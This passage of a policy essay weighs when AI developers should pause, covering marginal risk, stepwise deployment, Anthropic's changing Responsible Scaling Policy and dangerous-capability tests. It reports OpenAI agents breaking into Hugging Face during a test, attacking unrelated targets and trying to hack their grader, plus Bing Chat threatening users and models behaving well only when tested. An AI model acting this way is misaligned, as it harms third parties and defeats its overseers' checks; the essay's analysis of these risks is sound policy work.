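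The argument barely covers cases where an AI system acts on its own. In the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI's own agents did the hacking during a test, so no criminal had to obtain the model or plan the attack. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that strong computer security also protects against a system acting on its own. That helps, but the system already has access, and the attack doesn't require a willing criminal.

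### Measuring the added risk

If information about explosives is already in a library, a chatbot that repeats it adds little danger. Bommasani and colleagues therefore want researchers to compare AI models with existing technologies such as search engines. Government advisers have used the same framework, known as marginal risk, to compare open-weight models, which anyone can download, with models that a company keeps on its own servers.

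Comparing an AI system with existing tools can change the meaning of an alarming result. Bengio and colleagues report that in one competition an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. But security workers already had fuzzers, programs that feed huge numbers of strange inputs into software to see what breaks. Narayanan and Kapoor note that such tools have found flaws at superhuman scale for years and that anyone can download them. They became mainly defensive tools because the owner of a system can examine it more thoroughly than an outsider can. So a more useful measure for a pause trigger would be how many serious flaws the agent finds that the best existing tools miss.

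Marginal risk is the right thing to measure, at least for deciding whether one model should go ahead, but it depends heavily on the baseline. Suppose each new model makes a certain attack 10% more likely to succeed than its predecessor did. A developer who compares each model only with the one before it could approve ten in a row, because each adds only a little risk. By the tenth, the attack is 2.6 times as likely to succeed as it was at the start. A fixed baseline captures this cumulative increase, which is why OpenAI's comparison with the tools of about 2021 matters.

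Competition creates a similar problem. If five companies are about to release equally dangerous models, each can truthfully claim that its release adds almost no risk, since attackers could use one of the other four, but the five releases together may add a great deal. A company can use marginal risk to decide whether pausing alone would help, but a government that can restrain all five should consider their combined risk.

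Some of the evidence is also hard to get. Researchers can compare fraud losses before and after criminals adopt a new tool, but for biological weapons they can run only limited trials. Casado complained in 2024 that discussion of marginal risk was still based on "research questions and hypotheticals". Casper and colleagues answer that forecasts of future marginal risk will always be somewhat speculative. If so, waiting for firm evidence of marginal risk would mean always acting too late on the worst weapons. Several developers took a middle course in 2025. After tests couldn't rule out that their models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons, these developers released the models with extra safeguards, Bengio and colleagues report.

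### Deploying in small steps

Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to give AI systems important work only after the systems have done minor work well. They imagine a robot told to get paperclips from a store as quickly as possible. If it took the order literally, it might ignore traffic laws or try to steal, and its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone trusted it with something more serious. When developers do this deliberately, they call it *iterative deployment*. They release a system in a limited way, watch what goes wrong, and fix it before releasing the system more widely.

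Narayanan and Kapoor's best example is self-driving cars. Better software could drive in more realistic conditions, which produced data for making still better software. The process took more than two decades because safety limited how far each step could go. Waymo moved cautiously and now leads its rivals on safety. Cruise was more aggressive and lost its license, which they think is largely why it fell behind.

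This is perhaps the strongest argument for waiting, and it works very well for common faults but badly for rare disasters. A fault that shows up once in 10,000 uses will appear about 100 times in a million, enough for a developer to notice and study it. For rare disasters, Casper and colleagues recall that the space shuttle *Challenger* flew nine successful missions before the explosion in 1986. If every flight had carried the same independent chance of disaster, nine successes would have shown, with 95% confidence, only that the chance was below about 28%. Lowering that limit to 1% would have taken 299 flights without a disaster. An AI developer can collect successes much faster than NASA could, but its next model will be a different system, and the old record may not apply to it.

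Stepwise deployment also assumes that developers learn from small failures and tell others about them. In February 2023 Microsoft released Bing Chat, a search assistant that sometimes threatened its users. It couldn't harm them directly, so the threats were a warning that came at little risk. But Casper and colleagues note that Microsoft never published a report on the technical and organizational decisions behind the behavior, so researchers elsewhere lost the chance to learn from it.

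A deceptive system would be a harder problem, since it might behave well at every early step and cause harm only when it had more power. Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as an important engineering problem. They expect better AI to help detect it, and point out that investigators can examine a model's internals. They may be right, but until those methods are reliable, good behavior in early steps is weaker evidence of safety if the model can detect that it is being tested.

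The Hugging Face break-in fits both sides' expectations. It did little damage and led OpenAI to tighten its security, much as supporters of small steps would predict. But Narayanan and Kapoor had written in 2025 that AI's risks arise mainly from deployment rather than development, and the break-in happened during a test, so caution about release would not have prevented it.

The next warning may also not be as visible. Ajeya Cotra, who helped investigate the incident, thinks later groups of agents could be better at hiding what they did. The Nation's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* quotes her as doubting that people will get "such a clear warning shot before it's too late".

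### Rules made before the evidence

A government that acts early may write rules for the wrong thing. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a law that treats all AI used in insurance as high-risk, though some of it is used to decide whether people get paid and some just turns scanned forms into text. Once companies have organized themselves around such a category, it is hard to change. Bommasani and colleagues similarly argued in 2024 that laws triggered by the amount of computing power used in training set their thresholds without solid evidence.

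Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, would reserve intervention for "proven, empirical risks at the frontier". In *How to Handle "The Adolescence of Technology" Like Adults* (2026), he gives the smaller-scale example of legislators in Utah and Washington who want AI companion services to remind people, in some proposals every hour, that they are using such a service. Nobody knows whether the reminders would work, and people might start ignoring more important ones. Amodei, who wants more regulation than Frazier, also warns that it is "very easy to set rules about the wrong things" when a technology is changing fast.

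Early rules can also give large companies an advantage over small ones, because a large developer can more easily pay lawyers and testers. Lawmakers have tried to avoid this in two state AI safety laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, by applying certain provisions only to companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue. Frazier notes that startups dispute whether such exemptions spare them the extra cost. Narayanan and Kapoor worry about safety as well as competition, because if most applications depend on a few companies' models, one flaw can affect all of them, as happened when computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s.

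These are good objections to detailed rules about particular products. They hold for large harms too, because a badly aimed rule doesn't prevent a disaster either. They are weaker against a pause trigger tied to one dangerous ability. If a company that makes one of the most advanced models stops training it, smaller rivals gain rather than lose. A legislature can also limit how long a mistaken trigger stays in force by adding a sunset clause, which makes a law expire unless lawmakers renew it. Frazier recommends such clauses.

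Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a democratic state cannot legitimately restrict people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject, and they include the belief in an uncontrollable superintelligence among these. This counts against compulsory pauses but not against a company's decision to pause its own work. The argument also leaves out the people who would suffer if a developer wrongly believed its model was safe, many of whom could reasonably reject that belief.

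In their 2026 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor offer a more practical standard: an intervention is more "extraordinary" the more it acts on anticipated harm, burdens people not directly responsible for the harm, and bypasses normal lawmaking. An emergency order against a model because criminals might misuse it would have all three features. A law passed in advance that required a halt once specialists confirmed a dangerous ability would go through normal lawmaking and rest on firmer evidence. If the danger was that the developer's own agents would break into other people's computers, the burden would also fall on the responsible party.

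### What changed in 2026

Narayanan and Kapoor have changed their position somewhat since 2025. In the original essay, they argued that automated flaw-finding tends to favor defenders, and that restricting it would be counterproductive unless that changed. The journalist Derek Thompson challenged them in May 2026 in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, asking whether AI was really normal and arguing that its unpredictable dangers could justify extraordinary government action.

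In their reply that month, they conceded that AI might again upset the balance between attackers and defenders. They expected schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies to be at real risk, and accepted that restricting access to advanced models "might be helpful in the short run". They still wanted most of the effort to go into defenses. They suggested that governments had neglected defenses because strengthening society requires legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies, while a president acting alone can restrict a few AI companies.

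In September, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) published a longer response to the summer's incidents, *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*. They presented their position as "a middle ground between the cybersecurity and AI safety communities" and described the 13,000-word essay as their most substantial writing on AI safety since their original essay. In 2025 they had called catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative risk they discussed, but they now used the term "loss-of-control incidents" for actions that agents at OpenAI and Anthropic had already taken.

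The change suggests that their view responds to evidence, as one would hope of people who ask for it, though it doesn't amount to support for early pauses. The change also illustrates the downside of waiting, since the evidence that made loss of control a practical concern came from agents that had already broken into other people's systems.

### The evidence dilemma

Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma". AI abilities change quickly, while evidence about their effects takes time to collect and assess. Governments that act too early may entrench measures that don't work or do harm, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious risks.

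The evidence is also uneven. It is robust for harm from AI-generated media and for AI's ability to find security flaws. For risks that depend on future abilities, researchers rely more on modeling, theory and controlled laboratory studies. Someone who demands the same standard of proof for every risk will therefore act on the familiar ones and neglect the new ones. Evidence can also go out of date quickly. In February 2026 the report concluded that current systems lacked the abilities needed for a loss of control with no clear way back. The Hugging Face break-in five months later wasn't a loss of control of that kind, but it made the conclusion much less reassuring.

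Casper and colleagues argue that the evidence is biased too. Companies choose what to disclose, researchers study what they can measure, and the industry that would be regulated funds much of the research. They point out that tobacco and fossil fuel companies used calls for more research to delay regulation. They also criticize Bommasani and colleagues because five of the 17 authors had industry affiliations that the article didn't disclose. A note was later added to the article saying that some authors had unlisted affiliations, without naming them. This is a fair reason to read the demand for a high standard of proof carefully, but it doesn't show that the demand is wrong.

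Their main proposal is to separate two kinds of regulation. *Substantive* regulation limits what developers may do with their systems, and a lack of evidence can be a reason to postpone it. *Process* regulation governs how developers work, for example by making them register models, assess risks and report incidents. A lack of evidence is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because they produce the missing evidence. If a registration rule covers too many companies, the main downside is some extra paperwork.

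There is wide agreement on this part. Bommasani and colleagues asked for reporting of harmful events and suggested a registry of capable models. Narayanan and Kapoor support reporting requirements and protection for whistleblowers. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a statement of points on which AI researchers around the world agree, asks governments to set up "evidence-generating reporting infrastructure" for the leading developers. But governments were slow to start. In February 2025, Casper and colleagues compared Brazil, Canada, China, the EU, South Korea, the UK and the US and found that none fully required an independent outside assessment of a model's risks.

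People who would wait could also commit in advance to what they will accept as proof. The blueprint proposed by Bommasani and colleagues is, according to Transformer, very close to an if-then commitment. People who disagree about how likely a danger is can still agree on what to do if a test confirms it. But the 2024 proposal left the conditions and responses for others to fill in, and Casper and colleagues call its milestones "unworkably vague". Until someone names the finding that would be enough, a skeptic can respond to every new result by asking for another. And a legislature that takes two years to pass a law has to start before a test confirms the danger if the law is to be ready in time.

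Even good reporting rules and an agreed trigger don't settle whether a system should keep running while it is being tested. Under a registration rule, the government would have known about Heron in March, but the developer would still have had to decide whether to keep it running until the specialists reported in May.

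## The case for pausing now and the case against promising to pause alone

An early trigger would have stopped work on Heron in March, and a late one in May or September. Some people trust neither trigger, because they expect companies to argue about whether a model has met the condition or to find out too late that it has. They want the most advanced work to stop now. Others object to a company promising to pause alone, whatever the trigger, because they think this achieves little while rivals carry on. Many of them want the leading companies to slow down together.

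### Stopping without a trigger

The open letter of March 2023 asked for an immediate pause. By late 2026, supporters of a pause could cite three years of experience with more selective rules. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, told a New York Times conference on 18 November 2026 that he used to favor narrow technical rules, but AI companies had blocked them for years. Now "we're going to need a more blunt intervention", he said, as Constantin (2026) reported in *DealBook AGI panel*.

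Hendrycks wants an indefinite pause on the biggest training runs. Companies could still sell access to their existing models and train narrow ones, such as voice models or AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. During the pause, they could make existing models more reliable, close jailbreaks and backdoors, and help patch critical infrastructure.

A blunt rule is harder to dispute than a precise one. If regulators defined the biggest training runs by computing power, nobody would have to interpret a test. But computing power is a poor guide to danger, so the rule would produce many false alarms.

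How much that matters depends on how common dangerous models are. In the invented example, 20 of 1,000 models were dangerous, and pausing all of them was better than pausing just the flagged ones only if a missed danger was more than 392 times as bad as a false alarm. With a test that was no better, that threshold would fall to 32 times if 200 models were dangerous and to 8 times if 500 were. So someone who thinks the next generation of AI is as likely as not to be dangerous can favor a general pause without putting an extreme value on avoiding disaster.

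The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, wants to stop now partly because it doubts the tests for dangerous models. Writing for the group in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) says that contested judgment calls about blocking a model seem unavoidable given the state of the science. He would still let governments make those calls, because he trusts companies less. But the group sees more promise in capping the computing power companies use for AI research, since a cap doesn't require anyone to find that a particular model is dangerous.

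The group would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and to show China that the United States was serious. Negotiators would then try very hard to agree on an international slowdown. The plan sets a condition for resuming development rather than for pausing it. If negotiations failed and the Chinese government seemed determined to race to superintelligence, American developers would resume, as slowly as they could without losing.

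Lifland thinks that making the risk very small will take many years of slower progress, far longer than America's lead over China. He reads Amodei as believing that an American slowdown might be enough. If Lifland is right, a pause that begins shortly before the danger arrives would have to last for years, and a company could not sustain it alone. But his "many years" is a judgment about unsolved research problems, and nobody can reliably predict when they will be solved. Amodei's optimism is no better supported. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts more than he argues that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

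### Enforcing a general pause

Max Hodak, who co-founded the brain-implant company Neuralink, shared the stage with Hendrycks and objected that enforcing a ban on training would take "an exhaustive surveillance state".

One group of researchers thinks governments could monitor chips instead of people. Several of them describe their plan, a "hardwired pause", in Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*. Factories would stop making chips that can train frontier models and instead make chips that can only run approved ones. Governments would phase out the older chips as the new ones became available. This is conceivable because the supply chain is narrow. Only one firm, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the most advanced machines for printing chips, and it depends on mirrors from one German firm, Zeiss.

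They concede that someone training a small model on one computer might escape detection. But a cheat who wanted to go well beyond current models would need to run hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years and persuade the world that the chips were for something else.

They estimate that such a pause could last a decade or more, depending partly on how quickly training becomes more efficient. Suppose a cheat can hide 1% of the computing power that a forbidden model would need today. If better methods cut the requirement by a third each year, the hidden chips could train the model after about 11 years, or after about four if the yearly cut is two thirds. A pause on large experiments would probably slow those gains, but nobody knows by how much.

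The plan answers much of Hodak's objection, because inspecting a few factories takes less surveillance than watching every programmer. But the governments that control the supply chain still have to cooperate, and getting them to do so may be harder than counting chips.

### Whether a later pause would be better

Supporters of a conditional pause argued in 2023 that a later pause would give researchers better models to study and attract more political support. The first argument could justify delaying a pause indefinitely, because researchers will nearly always learn more from next year's model than from this year's.

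Delaying a pause makes sense only while the expected gain in its usefulness outweighs the added risk that it comes too late. Suppose waiting another month makes a pause 5% more useful but adds a 2% chance that a dangerous system arrives first and makes the pause worthless. Waiting then multiplies the pause's expected value by 1.05 × 0.98, or about 1.03, so it is worth waiting. If that chance is 8% instead, the result is about 0.97, and the pause should start now.

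Two of Amodei's own views support an earlier pause than he wants. He considers current models an "almost endless gold mine of insight" into what can go wrong, so researchers have less to gain by waiting for better ones. He also thinks progress has become drastically faster, which makes a late pause more dangerous. He rejects a pause for other reasons, including the risk that authoritarian states would build the technology first.

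The prediction about political support did not come true as expected. Models became far more capable between 2023 and early 2026, but interest in regulation fell in the United States. Anthropic had hoped that when a model reached one of the company's thresholds, the evidence would persuade other companies and governments to act. In February 2026, it reported that this had mostly not happened and that policymakers had turned toward competitiveness and economic growth.

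Support grew quickly only after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September, said warning shots like this one had made agreements between American companies more viable, according to WYSO's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026). Hendrycks added that the November midterm elections showed how strongly voters felt, and that politicians in Washington could now discuss a pause openly.

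Anyone who waits for enough support may therefore be waiting for confirmed harm, even if the formal trigger is a test result. The confirmed harm in 2026 was small, and the case for pausing now is strongest for people who doubt that the next harm will be small too.

### Anthropic's promise, 2023 to 2026

For more than two years, Anthropic had a policy that seemed to oblige it to pause alone. Version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 19 September 2023, set out AI Safety Levels (ASLs) loosely modeled on the US government's safety levels for handling dangerous biological materials. Each level required stricter safeguards than the one below. Claude 2, the company's model at the time, was at ASL-2. A model reached ASL-3 if, for example, access to it would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse.

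Anthropic wrote that the scheme bound it to "pause the scaling" of its models, hold back new releases, or both, if its safety procedures could not keep up. It used "scaling" to mean making models more capable, whether through more computing power or better methods.

Under the policy, if a test suggested that a model was close to the next level before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic would pause training and check whether the test had been too cautious. If the model was in fact close, Anthropic would not resume training until the new safeguards were in place. If the model had already passed that level, Anthropic would lock down its weights and consider deleting them. The company also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, written in response to a British government initiative, called the commitment to pause perhaps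 the most notable aspect of the policy.

Anthropic said it might loosen the rules only in an extreme emergency, for example if a rogue state was about to cause a global catastrophe. Otherwise, it wrote in a footnote, the fact that other companies' models posed a catastrophic risk "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to".

In October 2024, version 2.0 replaced the fixed tests with a requirement to make a positive case that a model was far enough from each threshold. By May 2025, version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) stated what the company would do if it couldn't make that case: "we will act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold". Possible danger was therefore enough to trigger a response, though the response was usually stronger safeguards rather than a pause.

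Anthropic loosened other parts of its policy over the same period. In 2024 it dropped the requirement for a sixfold safety buffer, and in March 2025 it gave up its promise to define the tests for each level before building models at the level below. In May 2025 it put its ASL-3 safeguards into force and decided that ASL-3 security didn't need to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. It argued that the relevant threats mostly didn't depend on such thefts.

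The largest change came on 24 February 2026, when version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* separated what the company would do itself from what it thought the whole industry should do. The strict conditions for keeping catastrophic risk low became recommendations to the industry, and Anthropic wrote that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It argued that if one developer paused while others went on without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. It conceded that this situation had not yet arisen.

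Version 3.0 still requires Anthropic to delay development and deployment in two situations, both of which involve a model able to speed up research dramatically:

- **Anthropic is ahead.** It has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It will then delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
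- **Every relevant competitor is careful.** It has strong evidence that all of them can make such an argument about their own models. It will then delay until its own safety is at least as good as theirs.

Neither rule applies in a close race with one careless rival, which is also when a company is most tempted to cut corners. Both rules require good evidence about competitors, so Anthropic has no duty to wait if it can't tell what its competitors are doing.

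The new policy also allows the reasoning that the 2023 footnote ruled out. If Anthropic judges the industry's overall risk to be high but goes ahead largely because other companies' models pose much of that risk anyway, it must say so in a public risk report. Its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report. This is a safeguard, but it is much weaker than a duty to stop.

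Later versions softened the change slightly. In version 3.1, on 2 April, Anthropic made explicit that it might pause in other situations too. By version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, the company wrote that it "would strongly consider pausing development and/or deployment" to make its models safer. This states an intention without setting any condition, so an outsider could never show that Anthropic had broken it.

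Version 3.4 also shows how hard it is to define a trigger. A model can meet the threshold for automated research if AI appears to have doubled the overall pace of progress. Anthropic clarified that the threshold is not met if AI is making progress dramatically faster than it would otherwise be but the overall pace stays constant because other sources of progress have slowed. Anthropic wants to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, which a constant pace would not indicate. METR's finding in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI would therefore not establish that the threshold had been met, even if the figure were exactly two.

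### The gap between "not shown safe" and "shown dangerous"

Karnofsky, who had helped invent these policies, led the work on version 3.0. He joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and began pushing for the change the next month. He gives his own reasons, which he distinguishes from the company's, in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026).

He thinks the original design assumed that a company could show the risk was low until a model crossed a single line, and could then show everyone that the risk was high. A pause at that moment would be both necessary and persuasive. In practice, Anthropic found a wide gap between those two points. In May 2025 it could no longer make a good case that its models posed little risk of helping novices make weapons. More than nine months later, after a large randomized trial and other work, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was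 high.

A company that had promised to pause would have to do so at the start of this gap, when it had the least evidence of danger to show. Karnofsky expects the pause would "mostly be seen as crying wolf". It would make the company look deluded, encourage its rivals, and probably help them raise money and hire people. He says some companies not far behind would see a rival's pause as an opportunity. He adds that the leader of a race is the most credible party to propose a draw, so a company that falls behind may also lose some influence over regulation.

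In the error-cost formula, his argument is that r, the fraction of the expected loss that a pause removes, is very small when one company pauses alone. If the pause makes rivals go faster or hands the lead to a less careful company, r can be negative, and then no probability of danger is high enough to justify pausing.

That argument is strong when the danger comes from the whole industry, such as when five companies sell equally dangerous models. It is much weaker when the danger is that a company's own agents will escape its control. If OpenAI stops running an agent that breaks into other people's computers, that agent stops doing damage, whatever Anthropic does.

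The promise also put pressure on the people who assessed the models. Under the old policy, Anthropic would have had to pause or slow down if it found that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds. That would have badly hurt the company and, in Karnofsky's view, done little to benefit the public. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the relevant abilities or that safeguards were on track. He doesn't think the company made unreasonable decisions, but he wanted to remove the pressure before it led to any.

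The higher levels also seemed out of reach. People generally understood them to require protection against theft by state-backed hackers, and Anthropic's leaders thought models might well reach the abilities that triggered this requirement within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to build that protection in time without pausing, possibly for years, or slowing down so much that it would amount to a pause. Staff had worked urgently toward ASL-3 because they could see how to get there. For ASL-4, they could either try projects that were unlikely to work or make small improvements and hope the deadline was far away.

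He concludes that a promise works best when it is ambitious but achievable, like a runner's attempt at a personal best. He credits the old policy with pushing Anthropic to build much better defenses against jailbreaks aimed at getting weapons advice. That work needed help from many teams that had other priorities.

Karnofsky can imagine circumstances in which pausing alone would be the best way to sound the alarm, and he has written a private document about them. But he has very little confidence that anyone could define them precisely enough to base a commitment on, because so much depends on the political climate and on who would find the evidence convincing. That is a fair reason for caution about promises, but without a public definition, the public can't tell whether those circumstances have arrived.

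### The complaint that Anthropic dropped the promise as it began to bind

In the first long reply to Karnofsky's post, a critic calls the change "a meaningful breaking of a promise". The critic recalls Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to the mast, as Odysseus was bound to keep him from steering toward the Sirens. When the critic complained that Anthropic was breaking vaguer commitments, employees pointed to the policy as a firm one. The critic also says that people who predicted Anthropic would revise the policy were often dismissed or insulted.

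The critic had also argued for some time that no AI company could keep out state-backed hackers and that Anthropic would change the requirement before having to meet it. Employees replied that the company was on track and would pause if it fell short. Anthropic did change the requirement first, as the critic had predicted.

Anthropic had reserved the right to revise the policy since the first version, but Karnofsky accepts that the company is responsible for giving people the impression of a firmer commitment. He and the critic hardly disagree about the timing. Karnofsky writes that the last possible moment for a change might come fairly soon, and that a rewrite on principle would send rivals a better signal than a retreat at the deadline. The critic sees the same timing as evidence that the company would keep the promise only while it required little sacrifice.

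If Anthropic had waited to rewrite its policy, it might have had a better choice than Karnofsky expected. Five months after the rewrite, the public saw an example of AI agents out of control in the Hugging Face break-in. By Karnofsky's reasoning, a pause is more persuasive when the evidence is clear to outsiders, so a company still bound by the old policy could have explained a pause more easily in August than in February. But nobody could have counted on such an event, and it revealed little about Anthropic's own models.

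His point about assessors also supports a different remedy. If a severe penalty tempts a company to find its own model harmless, the company can let somebody else assess the model instead of removing the penalty. Version 3.0 requires outside reviewers, but only for extremely capable models and only if Anthropic has withheld important information from the public report. Karnofsky says that Anthropic wants outside reviews much sooner, but that few organizations are both expert and independent enough to do them.

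He had also written that he did not believe such a policy would make any leading company pause or slow down significantly by itself. OpenAI's pauses that summer are a partial counterexample, though they lasted only weeks and much of its other work continued.

### From pausing alone to slowing together

If a company can't usefully stop alone, one response is to carry on and another is to make it possible for everyone to slow down at once. During 2026, many people in the industry moved toward the second response.

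In January, Amodei argued that others would build the technology whatever one company did, according to Mowshowitz's *On The Adolescence of Technology*. In July, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short statement that eventually had 1,386 signatures. They warned that AI research might soon be automated and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. They wrote that each company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" needed to set the pace deliberately.

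Amodei signed the statement, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind. The signers asked only for the means to slow down, though Semafor's *Trump eyes more AI restrictions following OpenAI’s model going rogue* reported the statement as industry leaders joining calls for a pause. They didn't say what should trigger a slowdown. That omission made the statement easier to sign and put off the dispute over early and late triggers.

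Some signers went further in personal comments. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing these mechanisms before the government got involved. Ilya Sutskever, who runs Safe Superintelligence, thought the plan would work only internationally and warned that a bad version could make things worse.

On 12 September, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called on the industry to slow the rate at which it improves its models. He says he was convinced by the Hugging Face break-in and by how drastically AI progress had sped up since about that summer, mainly because models were helping to build their successors. The agents' behavior in the break-in disturbed him. They attacked targets unrelated to their task that nobody had asked them to attack, sacrificed themselves for the group's success, and tried to hack the system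 that was grading them. He treats the incident as a warning to every company, partly because similar but milder ones had happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic.

Neither the acceleration nor the break-in was a test result showing that a particular model had crossed a threshold in Anthropic's policy. The acceleration is evidence of possible danger because it shows that time may be short, but it does not show that any system is unsafe. The break-in was confirmed harm, though small in scale and at another company. Amodei needed an actual incident to change his mind, but he did not wait for a serious one or for one at Anthropic.

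His plan has three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators roughly the access that employees have, so the evaluators could check whether the companies were keeping their commitments. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law prevents this. Third, democratic governments would try to reach agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step and left the slowing to the later steps, which depend on other companies and governments.

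Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied the same day that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to admit independent evaluators too, according to Reece's *Pacing the frontier* (2026). He also said that safety concerns would delay OpenAI's sale of shares to the public until 2027. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right". Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, also supported the idea, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, though President Trump rejected it and Chinese critics attacked it. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the whole plan. Both agreed with its direction, and Altman also agreed to admit evaluators, which doesn't by itself slow anyone down.

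Dave Karpf, a longtime critic of technology executives' manifestos, agreed that a commercial race makes serious harm more likely. But in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) notes that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and he questions whether the industry should police itself. A slowdown that everyone joins could preserve the leader's advantage. Karnofsky would say that Anthropic's lead makes its offer worth more, because the offer isn't a losing company's plea. Both points can be true, which is a good reason to let someone other than the leader set the terms.

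By the end of November, Amodei had proposed principles for a law, and Anthropic had slowed itself a little with its 14-day wait and its six-week training delay. Lifland's group used its own forecasting model to estimate how much such measures would achieve. The results are medians with wide uncertainty:

| Measure | Delay to fully automated AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
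|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait before new models help build the next ones | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait of the same kind | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

Both rows assume that developers keep the rule in force as AI takes over more of the research. The group estimates that the six-week training delay would put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, and thinks this is a slight underestimate. The delay has so little effect because the company's other research continues while the training run waits. If these estimates are roughly right, a company that wants to delay dangerous capabilities by years has to slow its research as well as its largest training run, and it seems unlikely to do that for long unless its competitors do too.

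Amodei still opposes a full stop, but he adds that if Anthropic ever came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, "we would stop". He doesn't say what evidence would persuade the company of that.

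## Whether tests can show danger before harm is done

Unless a disaster happens first, the evidence that persuades a company to stop will have to come mostly from tests. A trigger set at potential danger requires tests that can show a safe model is safe, or it will stop all development, while a trigger set at confirmed capability requires tests that can prove a model has a dangerous ability. Tests of whether the strongest models of 2025 could help with biological weapons neither ruled this out nor confirmed it.

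### From a test score to a risk

A dangerous-capability evaluation measures how well a model, or a person using it, performs a task that stands in for something harmful. The cheapest kind is a set of questions. Testers also give models long tasks that require software tools, or ask specialists to spend days trying to get dangerous help from the models. In an uplift trial, researchers compare people who have the model with people who have only the internet. Testers often use a version without safeguards so that refusals don't hide what the model can do.

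Inferring a risk from any of these scores takes several steps. The Virology Capabilities Test, from the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, has 322 questions about why laboratory experiments go wrong. Leading experts averaged 22% and the latest models score between 55% and 61%, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. But novices who took the test with AI help scored 28%, which is better than the experts but about half of what the models score alone, so much of a model's knowledge may never reach the person using it.

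The developer also has to judge how many people would try to make a biological weapon, how much the laboratory work, the need for materials and its own safeguards would hinder them, and how much damage a successful attempt would do. There is little evidence on any of this. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) concedes that the company's assessments rest on "hard-to-test assumptions" about how someone would make such a weapon.

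### Claude Opus 4 and the decision of May 2025

Anthropic's policy in 2025 required ASL-3 safeguards for any model that the company had not determined to be "sufficiently far below" its threshold for help with weapons of mass destruction. Claude Sonnet 3.7 was far enough below the threshold, but it had improved on some weapons-related biology tasks. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company decided after launching Sonnet 3.7 to have the safeguards ready for its next, most advanced model, whether or not that model turned out to need them.

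That model was Claude Opus 4. In one experiment, groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and the consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. People with only the internet averaged 25%. Those who also had Opus 4 averaged 63%, or 2.53 times as much. Anthropic had decided beforehand that a ratio of up to 2.8 would keep risk acceptable and that a ratio of 5 or more would add significant risk. The other tests pointed in different directions:

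| Test | Anthropic's threshold | Claude Opus 4's result |
|---|---|---|
| Planning trial with human participants | Up to 2.8 times the control score is acceptable; 5 times or more is a significant added risk | 2.53 times |
| Two long virology tasks | Below 50% rules the ability out; above 80% rules it in | 83% and 72% |
| Questions about biological weapons | Match or beat experts on 27 of 33 | 17 of 33 |
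| Virology Capabilities Test | Match the experts' 22.1% | Above it, as Sonnet 3.7 already was |
| Designing DNA that evades the checks of companies that make it to order | A design that works and also evades the checks | One or the other, never both |

Deloitte's biosecurity staff also questioned the model over three days. They found that it substantially increased risk in some parts of the process but made errors that would have stopped many attackers. Every participant in the planning trial made critical mistakes.

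Opus 4 passed on the ratio alone, but Anthropic judged the result too close to the limit to rule the danger out. That judgment seems right. Sonnet 3.7 had scored 1.53 under the same grading scheme, so the ratio had risen by 1.0 in one generation and was now less than 0.3 below the limit. The ratio was also imprecise because the groups were small. Each average had a range of plus or minus 13 points. If those ranges describe the error in the averages, the ratio could be as low as about 1.3, safely below the lower limit, or as high as about 6.3, well above the upper one.

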